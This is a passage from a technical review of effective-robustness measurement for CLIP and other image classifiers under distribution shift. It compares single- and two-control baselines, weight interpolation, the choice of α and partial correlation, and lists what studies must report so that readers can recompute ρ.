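| Shifted set | R², ImageNet and YFCC models | R², ImageNet and LAION models | Error, ImageNet and YFCC models | Error, ImageNet and LAION models |
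|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 → 0.999 | 0.992 → 0.999 | 1.44 → 0.54 | 1.33 → 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 → 0.965 | 0.216 → 0.982 | 2.55 → 1.30 | 9.23 → 1.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 → 0.945 | 0.281 → 0.937 | 1.56 → 1.31 | 7.90 → 2.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 → 0.936 | 0.849 → 0.906 | 2.60 → 1.98 | 2.88 → 2.38 |

Adding a control can never lower R² on the models used for the fit, so the small increases mean little. But with 107 models, this effect can't explain the increase from 0.216 to 0.982. ImageNet accuracy alone barely predicts how well a mixed collection of ImageNet and LAION models will do on renditions, while the two accuracies together predict it closely.

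The improvement is greatest on the two rendition sets, probably because renditions are common in LAION but rare in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training pictures. LAION accuracy therefore depends partly on how well a model recognises drawings, which ImageNet accuracy hardly measures.

The next table gives the average ρ of each group of models over the four shifted sets, in points.

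| Models | ρ, one control | ρ, two controls |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in the comparison with YFCC | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, in the comparison with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The average deviation from the plane over all the models is near zero because regression always puts the plane through their middle. The more important result is that each group's average is near zero too. With ImageNet accuracy as the only control, LAION models lead ImageNet models by 11 points, and with both controls the lead is gone. There is still some variation within these averages. The LAION models' average combines +1.8 on ObjectNet with −1.1 on ImageNet-Sketch, and individual ImageNet models typically differ from the plane by about four points on ObjectNet.

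Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. This goes further than Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution. On Shi and colleagues' account, a model that does well on web images has high accuracy on ImageNet-R for the same reason that a model that does well on ImageNet has high accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

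As a harder test, the team downloaded CLIP models that were not used in the fit, which other researchers had trained on LAION-400M with a ViT-B/32 encoder. Their average ρ was 22.6 points with accuracy controlled on one test set and 1.3 with two. It fell from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R. The plane was fitted to models trained on at most 15 million LAION pairs, so applying it to these models is a long extrapolation. Even for a plain zero-shot model with known training data, the prediction on ImageNet-R can be several points off.

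### Interpolation under two controls

The team also applied both measures to weight interpolation. They pretrained CLIP models on YFCC or LAION, fine-tuned them on ImageNet for 50,000 steps at two learning rates, and averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning at α = 0.5. They did not use any of these models in the fit. The values are ρ averaged over the four shifted sets, in points.

| Pretraining data | Controls | Fine-tuned | Interpolated | Lead of interpolation |
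|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ImageNet only | −1.29 | 8.29 | 9.6 |
| LAION | ImageNet and LAION | 2.01 | 4.68 | 2.7 |
| YFCC | ImageNet only | −0.99 | 3.30 | 4.3 |
| YFCC | ImageNet and YFCC | −0.25 | 1.63 | 1.9 |

The values with one control are much lower than the 21 and 28 points for the large CLIP model, partly because the baseline is different. Crabbé and colleagues fitted their line to ordinary ImageNet models. The line here is also fitted to LAION models and mixtures, which raise it enough that the ImageNet models average −5.05. The fine-tuned models, at −1.29, still score higher than the ordinary ImageNet models.

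Interpolation still has higher effective robustness than fine-tuning when LAION or YFCC accuracy is also controlled for, but its lead shrinks by almost three quarters with LAION and by more than half with YFCC. The models' actual accuracies on the shifted sets are the same in every row, so only the predicted accuracies change the lead. Adding LAION accuracy lowers the predicted accuracy of the fine-tuned models by 3.3 points and raises that of the interpolated models by 3.6. This is probably because fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces a model's accuracy on LAION images, and interpolation restores part of it.

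The earlier argument that two models with equal ImageNet accuracy get the same prediction from any baseline holds only when ImageNet accuracy is the sole control. A plane gives them the same prediction only if they also have equal accuracy on the web pictures. In the invented example above, raising a model's web accuracy from 50% to 60% while its ImageNet accuracy stays at 70% raises its predicted shifted accuracy by 4.0 points. If a fine-tuned model and its interpolated version differed in this way, and the interpolated model was six points more accurate under shift, its ρ would be six points higher with one control and two points higher with both.

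The results for each shifted set show where the remaining gain comes from. These are the LAION models.

| Shifted set | Fine-tuned, one control | Interpolated, one control | Fine-tuned, two controls | Interpolated, two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.12 | 1.72 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.45 | 13.08 | 2.27 | 7.40 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.47 | 16.84 | 7.50 | 10.21 |
| ObjectNet | −4.07 | 1.52 | −2.26 | 0.31 |

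ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch account for 94% of the interpolated models' remaining ρ. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the two photographic sets, ρ is below one point, no larger than the scatter among the baseline models.

Neither rendition result is good evidence for interpolation in particular. On ImageNet-Sketch, the ordinary fine-tuned models already have a ρ of 7.5, so averaging adds only 2.7 points. On ImageNet-R, averaging adds 5.1 points, but the interpolated models' ρ of 7.4 is almost the same as the 7.5 of the downloaded zero-shot models, which involve no fine-tuning or averaging. The plane may predict too low an accuracy on ImageNet-R for models unlike the ones in the fit.

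Interpolation's lead over fine-tuning is spread more evenly across the test sets than its ρ. ObjectNet contributes about a quarter of the lead, because ordinary fine-tuning drops the model below the plane there and averaging brings it back up. This recovery is the clearest effect of interpolation on ObjectNet with either pretraining source. With YFCC pretraining, the lead under two controls is 3.6 points on ImageNet-R, 2.4 on ObjectNet, 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.3 on ImageNet-V2.

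### How far the result can be trusted

Shi and colleagues draw no definite conclusion about WiSE-FT. Their method requires a test set for every distribution that a model was trained on, and an averaged model has no clear training distribution. Its weights are the midpoint between those of a model trained only on LAION and those of one then trained further on ImageNet, and no training run produced them. The same doubt applies to SLIP, which combines CLIP training with SimCLR. Its average ρ on YFCC dropped from 10.6 to 3.2 points.

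Their measurements give another reason for caution. Any statement about interpolation depends on both zero-shot and fine-tuned models, but the plane is much better than the line only at predicting the zero-shot ones. For the downloaded zero-shot models trained on LAION, the second control cut the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6. For the ordinary fine-tuned models, it cut the error only from 3.6 to 3.3, and on ImageNet-Sketch the error rose from 4.8 to 7.5.

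The comparison is also small. The pretrained models were CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 trained on about 15 million pairs, much smaller than the ViT-L/14@336px behind the best-known WiSE-FT results. Even the lower of the two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵, reduced accuracy under shift by eight points when Wortsman and colleagues used it with a different encoder. Gentler fine-tuning might have left interpolation less to recover, and the leads of 9.6 and 2.7 points would then both be too high. Under two controls, the fine-tuned LAION models had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in average ρ, so a lead of 2.7 is noticeable but not large.

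Nobody outside OpenAI can build a test set that matches the original CLIP's training data, because those data are private. A LAION test set might not be a good substitute, since Tu and colleagues found that models trained on LAION and on OpenAI's data have different strengths.

The method also assumes that the two reference sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets. This is plausible when the reference sets are ImageNet and Flickr photographs and the shifted set contains sketches. It is less plausible for LAION, which contains many sketches, so ImageNet-Sketch may hardly count as shifted data for a LAION model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the assumption holds for large-scale pretraining.

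They suggest using both measures, and don't intend the plane to replace the line when all the models were trained on the same data. On ImageNet-V2, the two measures ranked their LAION models in partly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). On ImageNet-R, the correlation was 0.65.

### Does the second control remove part of the effect?

The plane controls for accuracy on web pictures, but interpolation changes that accuracy. Averaging brings back part of the zero-shot weights, which restores some of the model's ability to recognise web pictures, and this ability may be what improves its answers on drawings and household photographs. If so, comparing only models with equal web accuracy would remove some of the gain we want to measure. Medical statistics has the same problem. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing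 patients with the same blood pressure *after* treatment will make the drug look useless.

The strength of this objection depends on whether recovering web accuracy causes the gain under shift. The explanation by Wortsman and colleagues, in which larger margins let the zero-shot model determine the prediction on shifted pictures, suggests that it does. Fine-tuning can also greatly reduce general ability. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports one set of results in which fine-tuning a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M lowered its accuracy from 59.6% to 14.2% on ImageNet and from 42.6% to 9.2% on average over eight shifted sets. The paper attributes the drop to forgetting and finds that CLIP models need a large enough fine-tuning set to stay robust. If forgetting lowers accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures together,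 a method that reverses it should raise both.

*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) provides similar evidence. Interpolation at α = 0.5 improved every fine-tuning method on DomainNet (photographs, sketches and other styles), where zero-shot CLIP is strong. On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, the methods did better without interpolation. We would expect this if interpolation works by recovering abilities the zero-shot model already had.

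But Wortsman and colleagues had found a clear gain on iWildCam despite a weak zero-shot model. The two studies may disagree because they fine-tuned differently. The mixture experiment by Andreassen and colleagues also counts against a simple causal link between web accuracy and robustness, because their network kept its performance on the pretraining data without gaining any ρ. Web accuracy may therefore indicate that the averaged model has kept useful features, without itself causing the gain. Controlling for it would still remove part of the gain.

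The objection doesn't favor the older measure, though, because it applies to ImageNet accuracy too. Fine-tuning and interpolation both change ImageNet accuracy, and ρ subtracts any gain under shift associated with that change. Relative robustness, τ, measures the whole effect of an intervention, which effective robustness has never done.

A developer who has a pretrained model and wants good accuracy on drawings as well as photographs should compare the shifted accuracies directly, because it doesn't matter to them whether the accuracy comes from web pictures. The lead of 2.7 points matters for a stronger claim, that averaging weights improves accuracy on unfamiliar pictures beyond what the model's accuracy on both kinds of training data would predict. With LAION pretraining, the evidence for that claim is weak, since almost all the remaining ρ is on renditions and LAION contains many renditions.

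### What later studies control for

Several later studies of robustness still control for accuracy on only one test set. Crabbé and colleagues discuss the two-dataset evaluation and note that no model stood out when YFCC also served as a source distribution, but they limit their analysis to shifts away from ImageNet, where zero-shot CLIP has a clear advantage. This fits their aim of finding what distinguishes the internals of models with this advantage from those without it. But this choice means their outlier features may indicate broad pretraining data more than a general ability to handle distribution shift.

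*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits its baseline to models trained from scratch on the reference dataset, after checking that their accuracies follow a strong linear trend on the probit scale. The paper measures how much pretraining helps, so controlling for accuracy on pretraining-like data would subtract some of that benefit. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also use only ImageNet accuracy in their plots. But they changed the pretraining data directly by removing renditions, which gives stronger evidence about the data's role than a statistical adjustment could.

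Controlling for accuracy on more test sets doesn't help if the models score almost the same on them. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested models that classify blood cells on images from different scanners. All of them scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the original domain. Because these scores varied so little, the slope of the fitted line was close to arbitrary, and ρ only repeated the models' ranking on the new scanners. In a separate experiment, the study fine-tuned a general image encoder on cells from one scanner and then trained a new classifier on top of it with other data. The gains were largest on the scanner used to fine-tune the encoder. Familiarity with the test scanner can therefore look like robustness, but the encoder had also learned the task from labelled cells, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

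The choice of shifted set can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of control can. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, to choose the pictures for CounterAnimal. They kept the animals for which changing the background moved this model's accuracy by more than five points. The pictures with the background on which it did best became the easy group, and those with the background on which it did worst became the hard group.

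That model dropped by 30.2 points from the easy group to the hard one, and the CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues used for their main experiments dropped by 13.2. When Wang and colleagues fitted one trend to the CLIP models and another to the ImageNet models, the ImageNet models appeared more robust. Part of this result comes from how the set was built, since its pictures were selected using a CLIP model's mistakes. Other CLIP models also dropped, so the weakness isn't limited to the model used for the selection. But the set still favours ImageNet models, just as ImageNet-A, which was filtered with ResNet-50, disadvantages them. A plane with two reference accuracies corrects for the models' training data, but not for which model's mistakes were used to build the test set.

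## What else must be reported for a robustness claim to be checked?

Many recent papers on fine-tuning don't calculate ρ. Their tables give each model's accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted test sets, and readers have to judge whether the shifted accuracy is higher than expected. How well they can judge this depends on what else the researchers report.

### Accuracies without a trend line

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents DiVE, a fine-tuning method that builds on the earlier FLYP. FLYP fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with the contrastive loss from pretraining, using sentences such as "a photo of a dog" as captions. Fine-tuning changes the encoders' outputs for every image and text. DiVE adds a penalty that pushes all these outputs to move by the same amount in the same direction, to keep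 their relative positions the same.

The team tested DiVE and FLYP with and without weight interpolation, starting from a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Their tables give accuracies but no trend line, so the ρ column below is calculated from those accuracies using Crabbé and colleagues' line. The last column is average accuracy on ten datasets that were not used in fine-tuning and have other classes, such as flowers, cars and pets.

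| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ρ | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 | 14.1 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| FLYP, interpolated | 82.5 | 62.3 | 20.0 | 57.3 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 20.9 | 63.7 |
| DiVE, interpolated | 82.6 | 63.5 | 21.1 | 64.6 |

Interpolation adds 2.8 points to FLYP's accuracy under distribution shift but only 0.3 to DiVE's. DiVE loses less during fine-tuning, so there is probably less for interpolation to recover, as with the masked-image method of Xiao and colleagues.

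The accuracies alone are enough to compare interpolated FLYP with DiVE, because both models score 82.5% on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the only control, DiVE's 0.9-point lead on the shifted test sets is also its lead in ρ. Adding a test set of web pictures as a second control could reduce that lead, because DiVE would probably score higher there. It is 6.4 points better on the ten other datasets, which suggests that it kept more of CLIP's general ability.

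Comparing DiVE with the zero-shot model requires a trend line. DiVE is 4.5 points more accurate under shift, but its ρ is nine points lower.

Even small differences in reference accuracy can matter. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes CLIP while training it to agree with a second copy whose weights are averaged over the whole training run. With a ViT-L/14 encoder, TRACER scores 86.3% on ImageNet and 75.3% under shift, while the rival method CaRot scores 87.0% and 74.1%. TRACER leads by 1.2 points under shift but by about 2.3 in ρ, because the line predicts lower accuracy under shift for a model with lower ImageNet accuracy.

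The same paper claims consistent accuracy gains under shift on three types of encoder. On one of them, ResNet-50, TRACER averages 42.73% and CaRot 42.71%, which is essentially no gain in accuracy, though TRACER's confidence estimates were better.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also report standard deviations over three training runs, which helps readers judge small leads, but these capture only the variation from random seeds. Two of their tables list the same baseline method on the same ViT-B/16 encoder, with 49.3% on ImageNet-A in one and 46.3% in the other, although both give a standard deviation of about 0.3. Implementation can evidently change results much more than the seed does.

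### Measuring whether an ability comes back

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ask whether a model keeps particular abilities during fine-tuning. In one test, the model matches a picture to a description that omits the species' name, such as "a bird with" followed by a list of features. They fine-tuned CLIP-style models on one set of bird species and tested them on other species at many points during training.

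In one run, a model fine-tuned with only species names started at about 13.9% on the held-out species and peaked between 15.6% and 17.7%. It had lost almost all of that gain by the checkpoint with the best name recognition on the training species. Interpolating the weights partly restored performance on the held-out species and kept accuracy high on the training species. Onda and colleagues conclude that the decline need not be permanent.

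This kind of result shows which ability is recovered by interpolation, which an average accuracy over several shifts can't show. But without baseline models, we can't tell whether the model recovers more of that ability than its reference accuracy would predict. The interpolation result also comes from a single setting. The team didn't interpolate the models trained with their own method, since some parts of those models have no counterpart in the pretrained one.

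The peak scores also tend to be too high, because the team took the highest of several noisy scores on the held-out test itself. This makes any decline measured from a peak look too large. Of 65 runs that peaked early on an unrelated set of classes, 54 lost more than 0.5 points afterwards, and the median loss was between 1.2 and 1.7 points, depending on the training method. The team uses the peak to describe a run, not to choose a model.

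### How the choice of α affects a claim

Choosing α raises the same problem. A researcher can test ten values with very little compute, and the claim depends on which one they report.

Wortsman and colleagues report results for α = 0.5, which they fixed in advance, and for an "optimal α". The optimal rows take the best value separately for each column of test results, so they don't describe a single model. For their large CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy reaches at least 87.0% and average shifted accuracy reaches 77.4%, but no value of α gives both. Combining these two figures gives a ρ of 28.5 points, while the model at α = 0.75, which has 87.0% ImageNet accuracy, has a ρ of 25.2.

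Suzuki and colleagues tried nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best reference accuracy on validation data. This rule doesn't use the shifted test sets, so it can't inflate shifted accuracy, but it may lower it. For Wortsman and colleagues' large model, the same rule would pick an α between 0.6 and 0.7, past the peak in shifted accuracy.

The reference score has a smaller problem. The team used ImageNet's validation set both to tune another setting and to report reference accuracy, so the same 50,000 images probably determined α and measured the result. That would inflate the interpolated model's ImageNet accuracy, by about 0.25 points on average if all nine models were equally good and their errors independent. Since a higher reference accuracy raises the predicted shifted accuracy, this would lower ρ by about 0.3 points. But interpolated DiVE leads plain DiVE by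 only 0.1 points on ImageNet, so that lead could come entirely from the way α was chosen. The appendix with these results doesn't state which α the rule chose.

Choosing α on the shifted test sets pushes ρ in the other direction. Xue and Xu (2026) did this in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* for a model that finds clothes matching a written query. They interpolated between a general image–text model and a version fine-tuned on fashion products, and tried ten values of α on the benchmarks they used for the final comparison. They chose α = 0.4, which gave the largest minimum margin over two rival models. They describe choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks as standard practice for WiSE-FT, though Wortsman and colleagues use a fixed 0.5 by default.

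They argue that there is little room for overfitting because the two endpoints are fixed and α is a single number. They also show that every tested value from 0.3 to 0.6 beat all the baselines, which reasonably addresses the suspicion that 0.4 was a lucky pick. But this doesn't remove errors that all the values share, because they were all tested on the same queries.

Whether the choice of α matters depends on the size of the lead. On Fashion200k, the main shifted benchmark, the score is the share of all products judged relevant that appear in the first ten results. The interpolated model scores 0.286, the general model 0.261 and the fine-tuned model 0.248. The interpolated model's leads over these two are too large for the choice of α to explain, but its lead over the strongest rival, which scores 0.283, is only 0.003. Xue and Xu warn against reading much into a gap of 0.022 on this benchmark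 because it is small compared with the noise. The same warning applies to the lead of 0.003, especially because the selection rule maximised the smallest lead.

An accuracy of 79.5% on a shifted test set of 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.4 points. Reporting the best of nine equally good models with independent errors would overstate accuracy by about 0.6 points on average. The actual bias is smaller because models with neighbouring values of α give the same answers on most images. It matters for leads of a few tenths of a point, but it can't explain the 8.3-point lead of interpolation over ordinary fine-tuning.

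Researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing the α with the highest ρ. For the large CLIP model, ρ falls all the way from α = 0 to α = 1, so that rule would choose the zero-shot model (α = 0).

### Partial correlation

Some studies remove the effect of reference accuracy with a partial correlation instead of ρ. It measures how closely two quantities are related once a third is held constant. With x for model size, y for shifted accuracy and z for reference accuracy,

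$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. The result describes a whole group of models, so unlike ρ it can't say how robust any one model is.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used it to ask whether larger networks are more robust. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually added one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style. In DeiT3, a family of networks in five sizes, the larger networks mostly lost less accuracy. But when the team controlled for reference accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358. They conclude that the larger networks do better only because their reference accuracy is higher.

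The conclusion is plausible, but the partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in the raw correlations. ImageNet accuracy rises with every step in model size in this family, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with shifted accuracy. The partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, controlling for ImageNet accuracy, is then −0.50 if their raw correlation is 0.90, and +0.31 if it is 0.95.

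Dünkel and colleagues also subtracted a fitted line from each model's shifted accuracy, which is close to calculating ρ. DeiT3 had ranked as more robust than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, but this correction reversed their order. A likely reason is that the original ranking measured how much accuracy each model lost as the change grew stronger. ConvNeXt falls from 93% on the unchanged generated pictures to 79% under the strongest change, while DeiT3 falls from 91% to 79%. DeiT3 loses less, but it is never clearly more accurate. A difference in ImageNet accuracy can't explain the reversal, because the two base-size models score 83.7% and 83.8% on ImageNet.

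Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, apply partial correlation to language models. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Throughout training they measured accuracy on the reference set and on seven shifted sets. For each shifted set they fitted a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from reference accuracy, then subtracted the predicted value from the actual one. ρ uses the same subtraction, but here the baseline consists of checkpoints of the model under test. They then tested whether the differences on one shifted set correlate with those on another.

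They found no general pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations more consistent. If the same holds for images, we can infer little about ρ on one shifted set from a high ρ on another.

Noise may explain part of this result. On some test sets the OPT models did no better than guessing, and differences between scores near chance are mostly random. One OPT model with 30 billion parameters averaged 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The OLMo2 models did better than chance on more sets, but they showed no clear pattern either. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data, and they studied only this task.

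### Why results are needed for each shift

An average over several shifts can hide a gain that exists on only one of them. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. To use one as a classifier, the team adds noise to a picture, has the model predict that noise once for each class, and chooses the class that gives the most accurate prediction. They compared a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet with ordinary classifiers trained on the same data. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

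| Test set | Diffusion classifier | ResNet-101 | ViT-L/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 79.1 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 30.2 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| ObjectNet | 33.9 | 39.1 | 32.1 | 39.9 |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier's ρ is between 15 and 25 points, depending on image size. Li and colleagues believe it is the first method to achieve a substantial ρ without extra training data. The classifier has no such advantage on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Measured against the line from Andreassen and colleagues, its ρ on ImageNet-V2 is about −1, within the normal scatter.

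Averaged over the three shifted sets, the diffusion classifier beats ResNet-101 by 7.2 points. It leads by 25.5 points on ImageNet-A and 1.2 on ImageNet-V2, but trails by 5.2 on ObjectNet. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the diffusion classifier is more robust in general.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gain arises because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, while a diffusion classifier may make different mistakes. Later evidence fits this explanation. On Dünkel and colleagues' generated snow and cartoon pictures, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary ViT and 5 for a ViT pretrained without labels. These are losses of accuracy, not values of ρ, but they show no general advantage for the diffusion classifier.

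DiVE beats FLYP on every shift, but its gains are also uneven, at 6.5 points on ImageNet-A, 5.8 on ImageNet-R, 3.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, 2.1 on ObjectNet and 0.8 on ImageNet-V2. For the interpolated versions, Suzuki and colleagues give only the average, so a reader can't see which shifts interpolation helped. Separate results also allow a separate trend line for each shift, which matters because the trends can differ a lot. In the CNS-Bench study, the slope ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 depending on the shift and its strength.

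### What a reader needs to recompute ρ

Even a model's pretraining data can be uncertain. Suzuki and colleagues write that their CLIP model was pretrained on LAION-400M. But its zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet and four of the five shifted sets match, to within rounding, those that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report for a model they attribute to Radford and colleagues, whose training data are private. Models trained on different data would be unlikely to agree so closely, so one of the descriptions may be wrong. Computing ρ with ImageNet as the only control doesn't require knowing the pretraining data, but deciding whether a LAION test set is the right second control does.

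To recompute ρ and judge what it means, a reader needs:

- **Baseline models:** which models set the trend, what data they were trained on, and their accuracies on each test set.
- **Fit:** the scale, slope and intercept for each shift, and how far the baseline models scatter around the line.
- **Both accuracies:** reference and shifted accuracy for every model, on the same classes and separately for each shift, including the zero-shot and fine-tuned models at the two ends of the interpolation.
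- **Rule for choosing α:** the value, the data used to choose it, and the result at α = 0.5 for comparison.
- **Pretraining data:** the exact pretrained model and its training set, so that others can build a second reference set or look for overlap with the test pictures.
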